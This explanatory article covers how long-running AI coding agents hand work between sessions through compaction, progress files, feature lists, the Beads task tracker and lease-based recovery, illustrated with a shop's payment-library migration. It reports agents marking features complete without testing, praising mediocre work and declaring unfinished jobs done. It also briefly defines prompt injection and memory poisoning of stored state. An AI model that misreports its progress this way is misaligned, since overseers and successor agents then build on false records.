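# Agent memory, task trackers and checkpoints in long-running AI software engineering

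## What does a coding agent leave behind when a session ends?

An AI coding agent is a program in which a large language model does software work by reading and editing source files, running commands and tests, and choosing its next step from the results. Many jobs take minutes, but some now run for a day or more. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which the company's agent, Codex, worked on a design tool for about 25 hours. It started from an empty repository (the folder that holds a project's code and the history of its changes) and produced about 30,000 lines of code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler over nearly 2,000 separate runs.

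Work on that scale exceeds what a model can attend to at once, so the agent stores notes, task lists, saved copies of files and the code itself outside the model and reads them back later.

### Why a long job outgrows the model

A model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the window holds the conversation, file contents, command output and standing instructions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Every step adds more text. Anthropic says in its guidance on context engineering that an agent in a loop keeps generating material that could matter for the next step, so the choice of what stays in the window has to be made repeatedly.

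Bigger context windows help up to a point. Several current Claude models take a million tokens, according to Anthropic's documentation, but the 25-hour Codex run used about 13 million (a total that may count some text more than once). Osmani (2026) also points out in *Long-running Agents* that a model's performance drops as the window fills, well before the hard limit, a problem engineers call context rot.

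A long job usually passes through many sessions. A session is one continuous run of an agent. The model's weights don't change between sessions, so the agent starts each one with no memory of earlier runs except what the harness loads from storage. The harness is the software that surrounds the model, runs its tools, stores its state and selects its input. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model coupled with a harness. It lists six components of the harness, which supply observations, manage context, run the loop, carry out actions, store state and files, and verify results.

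Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares an agent's successive sessions to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. The loss is slightly less complete in Claude Code, where a script can reopen an old session and ask it a question, as Anthropic's documentation on sessions explains. This works only while the old transcript still exists, and a new session that nobody connects to the old one has only the files.

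### What goes missing, and when

The mildest loss comes from compaction, when the harness replaces the older part of a session's text with a summary so that work can continue in the same context window. Claude Code does this automatically as the window nears its limit. The summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. The harness then re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently changed. For files longer than 5,000 tokens, Anthropic notes, it restores only the path. It also reloads the project's main instruction file from disk, so rules written there survive compaction more reliably than rules given only in the chat.

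OpenAI's version works similarly. It summarizes what is relevant and discards unimportant details, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours*. The weak point in any such scheme is that the model has to choose what to keep before anybody knows what the next ten hours of work will need.

A restart clears more, because the new session opens with a fresh window and only stored items carry over. Some harnesses restart on purpose. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its perceived context limit, which its engineers call "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this, so they cleared the window entirely and started a fresh agent with a structured handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not show this behavior, and Anthropic then let a single session run through a whole build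 with compaction. Newer models may need deliberate restarts less often, but sessions also end because somebody closes a terminal, gives the job to another agent, or opens a new session after a weekend away.

A session can crash in the middle of a command. Claude Code writes the conversation to disk as it goes, so a resumed session gets its messages and results back. But according to Anthropic, the resumed session does not rerun a tool that was still running when the process died, and it shows background work that was cut off only as a note that the work did not finish. If the interrupted command was changing a database, the agent has to inspect the database to see how far the change got.

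Other setups lose the conversation altogether. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes experiments in which Codex played ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games, for hours at a stretch. When Codex exited unexpectedly or was inactive for more than 30 minutes, a supervising program restarted it, up to ten times per game. The game server and the agent's working files survived, but anything the agent had worked out and not written down was lost. The new process began a new conversation, in which it was prompted to reconstruct the situation from what remained.

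### The kinds of stored state

The predecessor is the agent or session that began a task, and the successor is the one that takes it over. After a restart, the successor depends on recovery surfaces, which are any stored items that an agent reads in order to resume work. The term has no settled usage in the literature. Here it covers anything from a one-line note to a database, whether or not the contents are accurate. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of interrupted coding tasks, measures whether a separate successor can continue from the state its predecessor left, and how much effort that takes.

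| Kind of stored state | Who writes it | When an agent reads it | What question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file: a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the harness loads at the start of every session | Mostly people, sometimes from an agent's first draft | At the start of every session | What rules and conventions apply in this project? |
| Memory file: a persistent file that later sessions load, such as MEMORY.md | The agent itself | At the start of a session, with detail files opened on demand | What did earlier sessions learn about this user and this project? |
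| Progress file or handoff note: a running account of the work, or a note at the end of a piece of work for whoever continues it | The predecessor | When the successor takes over | How far did the work get, and what comes next? |
| Task tracker: a store of tasks with their status, owner and dependencies | Agents and people | Whenever an agent looks for work or updates a task | Which tasks are open, who has them, and what are they waiting for? |
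| Checkpoint: a saved copy of some part of an agent's state, from which a run can restart | The harness | On a rewind or a restart | What did this part of the state look like at that moment? |
| Session log: the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results | The harness | When someone resumes or investigates a session | What did the agent do and see, and in what order? |
| Repository: the code, its tests and its commits (saved sets of changes) | Agents and people | Throughout the work | What does the code do now, and who changed it? |

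Most long-running setups combine several of these. An earlier Anthropic harness paired a progress file with a list of features, and trackers such as Beads give agents a task list they can query. Products also differ in what they save. A Claude Code checkpoint, for example, covers edits to files but not changes the agent made to a remote system.

An agent can use what is saved on disk only after it is loaded into the context window. According to Anthropic's documentation on memory, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, and the agent has to open the file to read the rest. Loading a file doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The same page describes instruction and memory files as "context, not enforced configuration", and advises anyone who needs to be certain of blocking an action to use a hook, a command that the harness runs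 regardless of what the model decides.

Unlike the other rows in the table, the repository contains code that an agent can run to see what happens now, whereas a progress file only holds what somebody wrote about the code earlier. Tests are a partial exception, since the predecessor may have edited them too. The table omits permissions, credentials and commitments to the outside world, which *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts as state that an agent carries from one session to the next. For a coding agent, that could mean an access key that still works after the job it was for, or a half-finished deployment.

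### A shop changes its payment library

Take an online shop whose owner wants to replace the software library that handles payments. An agent gets the job as five tasks, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Route every payment call in the shop's code through one module.
2. Make that module charge cards through the new library.
3. Make it issue refunds through the new library.
4. Switch over the handling of payment notifications, the automatic messages in which the payment company reports that a charge or refund succeeded or failed.
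5. Remove the old library and its access keys.

The first session works for some hours and ends. The second opens with a fresh window and starts from a single line in the progress file: "task 3 done, tests pass, start task 4". From that sentence alone it cannot know:

- Who wrote the line, when, and on what evidence. The recorded origin of an entry is its provenance, and this entry has none.
- What "done" covers. Full refunds may go through the new library while partial refunds still use the old one.
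- Which tests passed, whether any of them issues a refund, and whether the predecessor altered or deleted a test along the way. The tests may have run against a stand-in for the payment company.
- Which version of the code the claim is about. The refund work may sit on another branch or in files that nobody committed. A colleague may have rewritten the module since, in which case the line is a stale record, a stored statement that was true at the time of writing and no longer is.
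- What the first session did outside the repository, such as adding a column to the shop's database or registering a new key with the payment company.
- What it tried and gave up on, and why.
- What the owner decided in conversation. Suppose she said that orders from before the switch must keep refunding through the old library. Task 5, as it stands in the list, would then break them.
- Whether "start task 4" comes from the owner, from the predecessor's own plan, or from somebody with no business giving orders.

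Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It could sit in a bug report from a stranger or in the manual of the new payment library. Memory poisoning occurs when false or malicious content gets into stored state and affects later sessions. Ding and colleagues stress that a poisoned entry can take effect long after the attacker's own session has ended, and that filtering the current prompt does not remove it.

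Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system and user messages take priority over text that tools return. The priority of stored state therefore depends on how it reaches the model. Anthropic explains that Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message. A progress file that the agent opens with a file-reading tool arrives as tool output instead. The line "task 3 done, tests pass, start task 4" would therefore have higher priority in CLAUDE.md than in the progress file, though being there would not make it more accurate.

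### Evidence or orders

The line in the progress file contains two claims and a command. An informative record is evidence the agent should check, while an authoritative record is one the agent should accept as settled or follow as an instruction. The line's wording doesn't show which kind it is. Ding and colleagues argue that stored state tends to shift from informative to authoritative unnoticed, so a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence just because the agent's search retrieves it more readily.

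There is a good case for trusting the line as written. Notes are meant to spare the next session the work of finding things out again, and a successor that rechecks every entry repeats much of that work. It also can't recheck some entries by reading the code, such as the owner's decision about old orders if the code doesn't record it.

But such a line may be wrong. The agent that did task 3 probably also marked it done, and Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. If partial refunds still use the old library, a later agent that trusts the line will build task 4 on incomplete work, and task 5 will then delete the code that partial refunds depend on. Each later record would repeat the first mistake, with more work depending on it. Should an agent treat the stored record as fact, or only as what an earlier session believed?

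## How do progress files and feature lists carry a job from one session to the next?

Coding agents mostly pass work from one session to the next through a few text files and the project's history in git, which records commits and lets developers compare or undo them. In November 2025, Anthropic published an unusually full account of one such arrangement. Its engineers wanted Claude to build complete web applications over many sessions, and one test project was a clone of claude.ai, the company's chat site.

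### The failures behind the design

Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a production-quality app when given only a one-line request and automatic compaction. Anthropic describes two patterns of failure. Early in a project, the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened from a half-built, undocumented feature, and it spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the app already worked and declare the job finished.

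The second mistake is easy to understand, because a new session can see from the code what has been built but not what is still missing. Unless somebody has written down the requirements, an app with 60 of its 200 planned features looks finished.

Another major failure, according to Anthropic, was that the agent tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. Anthropic also reports that the agent spent time in sessions working out how to run the app.

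### The first session and the ones after it

Anthropic's remedy uses one prompt for the first session and a different one for every later session. The company speaks of an "initializer agent" and a "coding agent", but as a footnote in the post explains, the two differ only in their opening user prompt. They share the same system prompt, tools and harness. The initializer session leaves four things behind:

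- `init.sh`, a script that starts the development server, so that later sessions can run the app.
- A feature list, which expands the user's short request into detailed requirements. For the claude.ai clone it had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing.
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what the agents have done.
- A first git commit, which shows what files the session added.

Each entry in the feature list has a category, a one-sentence description, the steps a tester would follow, and a field called `passes` that starts out false. In that format, the online shop's refund task might include this entry:

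```json
{
  "category": "refunds",
  "description": "Staff can refund part of an order through the new library",
  "steps": [
    "Pay for a test order of 40 euros",
    "Refund 15 euros from the order page",
    "Check that the new library handled the refund",
    "Check that the order now shows 25 euros paid"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Full refunds would have their own entry, so an agent that had moved only full refunds to the new library during a session could not mark both kinds of refund "done" at once.

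Later sessions may change only the `passes` field. The prompt forbids, in strong terms, removing or editing the tests in the list. Anthropic settled on JSON, a strict format for structured data, because Claude was less likely to improperly change or overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, ordinary text with light formatting. An agent can still rewrite the file despite both measures.

A later session then goes roughly as follows:

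1. It checks which directory it is in, because it may edit files only there.
2. It reads the progress file and the recent git history.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that doesn't pass yet.
4. It starts the app with `init.sh` and tries out the basic functions. In the claude.ai clone, that meant opening a new chat, sending a message and getting a reply. If something is broken, it repairs that first.
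5. It builds the one feature it picked and tests it.
6. It marks the feature as passing, commits the code with a descriptive message, and adds a summary to the progress file.

In step 4, the session tries the app before adding anything to it. Anthropic's reason is that if the previous session left the app broken, starting a new feature would probably make things worse. In the shop, a session that read "task 3 done" would start by issuing a refund. But the check covers only basic functions, so it could easily miss a fault in partial refunds.

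Testing in step 5 needed explicit prompting. Without it, Claude ran unit tests (which check small pieces of code in isolation) or sent requests to the server, and sometimes failed to notice that the feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic gave Claude Puppeteer, a tool that operates a web browser, and told it to test as a person would. Anthropic reported that performance then improved dramatically. Claude still couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that used them tended to have more bugs. In a later harness, a separate evaluator agent did the testing.

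Each session should also leave the code in what Anthropic calls a "clean state", meaning that it has no major bugs, is orderly and documented, and a developer could merge it into the main version of the project. The agent in the next session then has less to learn from the notes, because the project is already tidy and working.

The post gives no success rates and doesn't compare the harness with a version missing one of its files. It is good evidence that these failures happened, but weaker evidence of how much each file helped. Later experiments on handoff notes measured that more directly. Anthropic tuned the design for web applications and expected some of the lessons to carry over to fields such as scientific research.

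### Compaction or a fresh start

The harness still has to deal with a context window that fills up. It can compact the conversation or do a context reset, which starts a fresh agent with an empty window and a written handoff.

Compaction lets the agent continue without stopping, and the summary may include things that nobody would have put in a progress file, such as a half-formed suspicion about a bug. But as Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out, the harness can recover the messages it removed only if it stored them. Anthropic's hosted service for agents therefore keeps a separate log of everything that happened in a session.

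A reset drops the whole conversation, including failed attempts and clutter that may have been distracting the model. Only the handoff and the files on disk remain. Anthropic notes that the handoff must therefore contain enough for the next agent to continue cleanly, and that resets add complexity, tokens and delay to every run.

Products differ in what compaction keeps. In the first version for Codex, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary, which became the starting text for the rest of the conversation (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Codex now compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length. It sends the conversation to OpenAI's servers and gets back a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. Bolin writes that the encrypted item "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". OpenAI's *Compaction* describes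 it as opaque and not intended for people to interpret.

Vaughan (2026), a practitioner, reports in *Codex CLI Context Compaction* that Codex keeps a summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages, and discards the model's earlier replies, the results of its tools and the contents of files it had read. Each new summary replaces the previous one, and some detail is lost each time. Vaughan adds that users can make compaction happen earlier but can't delay it beyond 90% of the context window. According to GitHub, its own coding agent, Copilot CLI, starts compaction at about 80%.

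If Vaughan's description is right, the shop owner's remark about old orders has a fair chance of surviving compaction if it was recent enough, because she typed it herself. The agent's discovery that partial refunds still use the old library would be more likely to be lost, because it came from reading a file. It would survive only if the summary mentioned it or the agent had written it down elsewhere.

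### A workaround that a newer model made unnecessary

Anthropic's experience with context anxiety shows how much the choice between compaction and resets depends on the model. Anthropic explains that context anxiety could persist after compaction because the agent doesn't get a clean slate. A reset provides one, and resets also suited Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company's prompting guide says can save its state and continue in a fresh window.

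Anthropic's engineers dropped the resets with Opus 4.5, saying they had become "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, they also stopped dividing the build into one-feature sprints. They kept the planner, an agent that turns a short request into a full specification. Anthropic reports that without the planner, the coding agent started without a specification and produced an app with fewer features.

At least in one team's builds, the newer models could work without forced restarts and small steps, but they still did better with a written account of what to build. The engineers deliberately kept that account fairly general because they worried that an early technical mistake by the planner would spread into the code. A detailed feature list carries the same risk, since the agent reads it in every later session and may not change its descriptions.

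### When nothing prompts the agent to look back

After a reset, the harness can make the agent read its notes before it starts work. Compaction happens in the middle of the work, where there is no such obvious starting point. In *Automatic compaction does not trigger task-state recovery*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, SHINTARO reports that after automatic compaction Codex often continued mainly from its standing instructions. It lost track of completed work, earlier decisions and remaining tasks, and sometimes repeated work or proceeded on a wrong assumption. When SHINTARO told it to review the previous work and the current files, it reconstructed the situation correctly and carried on.

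This is one user's report, with no logs and no count of how often the problem occurred, which another forum member asked about. The explanation is still plausible, because the information was on disk and Codex could find it when asked. The problem seems to be that nothing told it to look. OpenAI's documentation describes the compacted item as carrying the context necessary to continue, and mentions no step in which the model compares that context with the repository.

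SHINTARO wants Codex to make such a check automatically, covering changed files, completed work, decisions, open problems and the next intended action. The suggested stopgap is a rule in AGENTS.md telling the agent to do this review whenever the task history seems incomplete. The rule avoids the phrase "after compaction" because the agent may not detect compaction. That wording is sensible, but an agent that misses the compaction may also treat its history as complete, so a harness that triggers the review itself would be more reliable.

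### Plan files for Codex

For long tasks, OpenAI advises writing a document from which an agent could start again with no memory. *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* provides a template for this document, which OpenAI calls an ExecPlan, or execution plan. The project's AGENTS.md contains a short rule for when to write one, and PLANS.md sets out the format. OpenAI says a very similar file has enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The company's later guide to modernizing old code uses the same two files.

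The template assumes a reader who has only the current files and the plan. Every term needs a plain explanation, and every step needs exact commands along with the output to expect. Several of the required sections deal with the handover:

- **Progress** is a checklist with times. If a step is only partly finished when the agent stops, the agent has to split it into what is done and what remains.
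- **Surprises & Discoveries** collects unexpected behavior, with a short piece of evidence such as test output.
- **Decision Log** gives each decision with its reason, date and author.
- **Idempotence and Recovery** explains which steps are safe to repeat and how to retry or undo the risky ones.

An accurate ExecPlan would have included several pieces of information missing from the shop's one-line note. The refund task would read "completed: full refunds; remaining: partial refunds", and the log would contain the owner's decision about old orders. Anthropic's feature list has no obvious place for that decision, although an agent could put it in the progress file.

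Under the template, Codex must also resolve ambiguities itself and not ask the user for next steps. The Decision Log will therefore contain both the agent's choices and the owner's, and a successor can tell them apart only if the agent recorded the author of each one correctly.

The 25-hour Codex run spread similar material over four Markdown files. The first set the goals, limits and conditions for calling the project done. The second listed milestones small enough to finish in one go, with commands to check each one and a rule that Codex had to fix any failure before moving on. The third explained how to work through the plan, and the fourth recorded progress, decisions and known problems. OpenAI's engineer calls this "durable project memory" and considers it the most important technique in the run. That is the opinion of the person who set it up, based on a single run, with no run without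 the files for comparison.

### Why ordinary files and git

Progress files and feature lists don't need special storage. Osmani writes that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, and that most of what the large companies have added makes it recoverable, secure and observable at scale. The memory feature Anthropic sells to developers also uses files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory in which Claude can create, read, update and delete them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* contrasts such simple methods with the common assumption that an agent's memory needs a retrieval system built around the model.

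One reason is that people can read the files. OpenAI's engineer could leave the 25-hour run for hours, then read the status file to see what had happened. He could also have corrected a wrong entry there. People can't read or correct an encrypted compaction item.

Git also lets an agent compare versions and go back to an earlier one. In Anthropic's harness, Claude could use it to undo a bad change and restore working code. If the agent commits the progress file together with the code, the note is tied to that version, and undoing the commit removes both the refund code and the line marking it as finished. A note that the agent writes after its last commit, or keeps outside the repository, isn't tied to a version in this way.

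Plain files also remain usable when a project changes models. Any model with a tool for reading files can open a feature list, whichever company trained it, whereas Claude presumably can't use the encrypted item from OpenAI. This matters even for a project that uses only one company's models, because it may go through several of them over months of work.

The advice about what to put in the files has changed. Claude Code's system prompt used to discourage the model from creating planning or decision documents unless the user asked for them. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut over 80% of that prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Claude Code now saves memories automatically. For specifications, Anthropic recommends richer material than a simple Markdown plan,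 such as an HTML mockup, existing code to imitate, or a detailed test suite. These are all files that the next session can read, and it can also run the test suite.

Entries in Anthropic's flat list have no fields for which agent is working on a feature or which other features must come first, which is a weakness once several agents share the list. A single agent hardly needs these fields, because it can work out a sensible order by reading the list. But if two agents open the file at the same moment, both may see that partial refunds are still failing and start to build them.

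## What does a task tracker add to notes in a file?

A task tracker stores each task as a separate record with fixed fields, so an agent can query which tasks are ready to start or who has a given task, rather than read a whole file to find out. If two agents request the same task at the same moment, the tracker can also assign it to only one of them, which a plain list can't do.

Beads, an open-source tracker that the programmer Steve Yegge released in October 2025, is the main example here. Agents use it through commands that begin with `bd`. Each task, or "bead", has an identifier, a title, a type, a priority from 0 to 4, a status, links to other tasks and, optionally, an assignee. Beads also keeps a history of changes.

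### Why Yegge gave up Markdown plans

In *Introducing Beads*, Yegge (2025) recalls trying for months to manage agents with Markdown files before he decided that all he wanted was "a fancy TODO list in Git". According to a machine-written summary, also on his site, his abandoned project had 605 obsolete plans. With that many files, an agent looking for open work first has to figure out which plans still apply.

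The README for Beads' *bd* (2025) promises proper issue tracking in place of "a swamp of rotten half-implemented markdown plans". It doesn't compare the tracker with a Markdown file that is kept up to date, and a tracker also goes stale if agents don't update it. The November edition says it is a common problem that agents create tasks during a session and forget to sync them at the end. Its remedy is a passage in AGENTS.md telling the agent to file the remaining work, run the tests, update the statuses and sync before it stops. The tracker therefore still needs an instruction file to make agents use it properly.

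Yegge has also adapted Beads to the agents that use it. Willison (2026) quotes him explaining that he watched which commands agents guessed and then made those commands work. By January 2026, Beads had more than 100 subcommands, and according to Yegge, agents needed much less prompting to use it.

### How `bd ready` finds the next task

An agent looking for work runs `bd ready`, which returns the tasks that somebody could start now. Leaving aside tasks that someone has deferred, the rule is short. If B(t) is the set of tasks that block task t, then

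$$\text{ready}(t) \iff \text{status}(t)=\text{open}\ \text{ and }\ \text{status}(b)=\text{closed for every } b \in B(t)$$

According to the Beads documentation, some links between tasks affect which tasks are ready to start. A `blocks` link means that one task must close before another can start. A `parent-child` link places a task inside a larger one, and whatever blocks the parent also blocks the child. Other links, such as `related` and `discovered-from`, do not affect readiness. A `discovered-from` link records that an agent found one task while working on another. Beads also rejects links that would form a circle, because tasks waiting for each other would never become ready.

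In the online shop, the records might look like this after the first session:

| Task | Waits for | What is true | Recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Route payment calls through one module | Nothing | Finished | Closed |
| 2. Charge cards through the new library | 1 | Finished | Closed |
| 3. Issue refunds through the new library | 1, 2 | Partial refunds still use the old library | Closed |
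| 4. Switch over payment notifications | 1, 2, 3 | Not started | Open |
| 5. Remove the old library and its keys | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Not started | Open |

`bd ready` correctly computes which tasks are ready from their recorded statuses, but task 3's status is wrong. If the predecessor had left task 3 open, the command would return only task 3. Because the predecessor closed it, the command returns task 4, and an agent asking for work has no particular reason to look at refunds again. Once somebody closes task 4, the command returns task 5, and the agent that takes it will delete code that partial refunds still need.

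A wrong line in a progress file could do the same damage, but a successor reading the file would see the claim that task 3 was done, perhaps next to a remark about partial refunds. `bd ready` lists only the task that closing task 3 unblocked, so the agent would have to think to open the closed record with `bd show`.

Separate records for full and partial refunds would help here, as they do in a feature list, provided that both blocked task 4.

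The type of link also matters. Suppose the agent on task 4 notices the fault and files a bug. The quick-start examples in Beads' *Introduction* show an agent linking a newly found bug to the earlier task with `discovered-from`. That link doesn't block anything, so the bug appears on the ready list, and task 5 does too as soon as task 4 closes, even if the bug is still open. To keep task 5 off the list until the bug is fixed, the agent also has to add a `blocks` link from the bug to task 5.

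Links in the table that look redundant can matter. Suppose an agent recorded only that task 5 depends on task 4 and task 4 depends on task 3. If the owner reopened task 3 after somebody had closed task 4, `bd ready` would return both task 3 and task 5, because task 5's only direct blocker is closed. If the agent had recorded every link in the table, `bd ready` would leave out task 5, because it would also depend directly on task 3.

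### Several writers, one set of records

Beads originally kept its tasks in a text file with one JSON record per line, committed to git alongside the code. Each machine also kept a copy in a local SQLite database for fast queries. Beads wrote changes to the text file after five seconds without another edit, and read the file back in when it was newer than the database, for example after a developer pulled a colleague's changes. This worked without much trouble for one agent but not for several.

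The first problem was that tasks were numbered in order (bd-1, bd-2), so two agents on separate branches could both create a bd-10, one about logins and the other about payments. After a merge, a link to bd-10 could refer to either task. Early versions could renumber the incoming task and update every mention of it inside the tracker, but a commit message or progress file that mentioned bd-10 would presumably keep the old number.

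In November 2025, version 0.20.1 replaced the numbers with short codes such as bd-a1b2. Beads now computes each code from the task's title, description, creator and creation time, so agents don't need to agree on the next number. The documentation claims that two agents creating tasks at the same time "cannot mint the same ID", which is slightly too strong. Four characters from 0–9 and a–f give 65,536 codes. For n tasks and N possible codes, the chance that at least two tasks share a code is roughly

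$$1-e^{-n^2/2N}$$

The November README puts the chance of a clash at 50% with about 304 tasks, but Beads didn't move to five characters until 500, when the formula gives a chance of about 85%. The README describes this threshold as conservative. Beads also lengthened a code whenever it detected a clash, which protected tasks in the same database. It can't check for clashes between unmerged branches, but these usually add few tasks. If two branches each add 20 tasks, the chance of a clash between them is about 0.6%. The current version adjusts the code length to keep the risk below a fixed limit.

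A more serious bug was in the import. According to the Beads release notes for version 0.9.6, the program could silently overwrite local changes after a git pull, undoing updates and reopening closed tasks. The project traced 22 lost tasks to the period of the bug, recovered the three worth keeping, and discarded the other 19, which were test data. Version 0.9.6 kept local changes by default and warned about conflicts.

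In the shop, this kind of fault could cause an import to reopen a task that an agent had finished, and another agent might do the work again. If the owner had reopened task 3 after discovering the problem with partial refunds, an import could also restore its status to "closed", which would release task 4 without her knowledge.

The release notes for Beads 0.9.6 listed no known issues, but the README of 22 October 2025 warned users against running Beads on several streams of work at once, because the 0.9 versions could duplicate and lose data. The release notes for the later version 0.26.1 list a fix titled "restore beads database after swarm corruption", though the title doesn't explain the cause.

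In early February 2026, Yegge moved Beads to Dolt, a database that versions its contents much as git versions files. *Restoring Beads Classic* (2026), published by DoltHub, the company that makes Dolt, reports that this let Beads handle far more agents but annoyed people working alone, who now had to run a database server. A DoltHub engineer therefore built a version that needs no server, which became the default. It lets one process write at a time while others wait. He tested it with several processes anyway, because "if an agent CAN do something, an agent WILL do it", and the tests exposed two bugs in Dolt.

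Upgrades can still leave the tracker with wrong information. The Beads documentation for version 1.3.4 tells some users to run `bd recompute-blocked` after a change to the database structure. This suggests that Beads stores which tasks are blocked rather than recalculating this each time. If so, the list of ready tasks could be wrong even when every status and link is right.

The history also has limits. In the October 2025 version, Beads recorded changes under the user's login name unless someone set a different name, so an agent running on the shop owner's laptop could close task 3 under her name. Beads can also summarize old closed tasks to save space, which has the same drawback as compaction, although users of that version could still recover the full text from git.

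### Closed in the tracker, not yet merged

Beads lost one advantage of the text file when it moved to Dolt. An agent could commit the text file together with the code, but with Dolt the status and the code are updated separately. An agent can therefore close a task while its code is still in a pull request, a proposed change not yet merged into the main version.

Beads' *Dependencies and Gates* describes a remedy for this: a gate, which is a special task that stays open until something outside the tracker happens. It can wait for a merged pull request, a successful run of the automated tests, a set time, a task in another project or a person's approval. An agent finishing the refund work would open its pull request, create a gate for the merge, make task 4 wait for the gate, and only then close task 3.

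Somebody also has to run or schedule `bd gate check`, which looks up the pull request and closes the gate if it has merged. Until it runs, task 4 waits, even if the code merged hours ago. The merge gate confirms only that the code merged, so partial refunds could still be missing from it. What evidence an agent should need before closing a task is a separate problem. For task 5, the owner could add a gate that requires her approval before anyone deletes the old library.

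### Claims, and what happens when a worker dies

If task 3 is the only ready task, two agents asking for work will both see it. In October 2025, Beads had no reliable way to handle this. According to its README, Beads would keep the version from whichever agent exported or committed last, and a better solution would need locks or a coordinating server.

According to Beads' *bd*, the current command, `bd update --claim`, sets the assignee and changes the status to "in progress" in a single atomic step. Because the step is atomic, no other agent's change can occur partway through, so if two agents try to claim the same task, one gets it and the other has to find another. This holds within one database, such as the copy shared by agents connected to the same Dolt server. Agents on two laptops with their own copies could presumably both claim task 3 and discover the clash only when they next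 synced.

If the agent crashes after claiming the refund work, the task stays marked as in progress. `bd ready` leaves out tasks in progress, so nobody else will see it there until something changes its status. A lease solves this by making the claim expire unless the worker keeps renewing it.

Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System* documents such a scheme in detail. Marcus runs many agents in parallel on tasks from a shared board. Whenever an agent calls one of Marcus's tools and includes its own ID, Marcus extends its lease, so agents don't need to send separate signals that they are alive. The time allowed depends on how far the task has got:

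| Progress on the task | Lease | Extra grace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 60 s | 20 s | 80 s |
| One report | 90 s | 30 s | 120 s |
| 25–75% complete | 120 s | 30 s | 150 s |
| Over 75% complete | 60 s | 15 s | 75 s |

Marcus takes a task away from an agent only if the lease has expired and the agent has been silent for more than 1.5 times the median gap between its updates. An agent that normally reports every minute is allowed 90 seconds of silence, and one that reports every three minutes is allowed four and a half minutes.

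The documentation describes one failure step by step. An agent reports 15% progress 40 seconds into a task, and its process dies at 55 seconds. A monitor that runs once a minute finds the expired lease at 175 seconds. It puts the task back on the board, clears the assignee, and removes the assignment from the server's memory so that the task no longer looks taken. Five seconds later, a second agent asks for work and gets the task along with a handoff note. The note includes the first agent's progress, the time it spent, and the git command for merging its branch.

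Every Marcus agent works on its own branch, so the successor can build on whatever the dead agent committed, but it doesn't get uncommitted edits. If the first agent had committed the code for full refunds and was halfway through partial refunds, the merge would bring over only the full refunds. The 15% is also just the dead agent's estimate.

Marcus can also treat a slow agent as dead. In the shop, an agent that usually reports every minute might run a ten-minute test suite without calling any of Marcus's tools, and it would lose its task. Marcus recreates the lease when the agent next reports progress, so at worst, according to the documentation, the task briefly appears as available. That seems optimistic, because in the documentation's own example another agent picks up the task within five seconds of its release. Two agents would then be working on refunds, on separate branches but possibly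 with the same payment company's test account. The documentation describes the design and its tests but gives no measured rate of such mistakes.

### Built-in task lists and ordinary issue trackers

Claude Code now has its own version of these ideas, called Tasks. According to dsebastien's *Claude Code Tasks*, they replaced the earlier to-do feature and can depend on one another, and every session using the same list receives each change. Claude Code stores them in a folder in the user's home directory, so, unlike the original Beads file, they aren't copied along with the repository. Both dsebastien's notes and Yegge say that Beads inspired the design, and Yegge adds that Anthropic briefly credited him in a blog post before taking it down.

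A shared list is also central to Claude Code's agent teams, which are off by default. One session leads, and its teammates claim tasks from the list and message each other. But Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents (helpers that report back to the main agent) for sequential tasks, edits to the same file, and work with many dependencies. The shop's job has five tasks in a strict order, so a team would spend most of its time waiting.

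It is less clear whether agents need a special tracker. The Beads README argues that GitHub Issues needs an internet connection, limits the number of requests and wasn't designed for agents. Beads is a rival tracker, and its arguments date from October 2025. They also matter less to a team whose agents are always online.

Marcus more conventionally uses a Kanban board, a set of task cards sorted by status, as its authoritative record. When an agent asks for work, the server chooses a card and assigns it. People already run projects on such boards, so the shop owner could see that refunds were marked as finished without having to learn any commands. If outsiders can also add cards, though, an agent may read text they wrote.

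Automatic assignment also makes a card's wording more important, because the agent may have no chance to ask what the card means. Osmani warns in *Claude Code Swarms* that agents given a task like "Build me an app" struggle and waste tokens, while a few clearly defined pieces of work tend to go well. The card for task 3 reads "issue refunds through the new library", and an agent could reasonably close it without trying a partial refund.

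## How much does a written record help the next agent?

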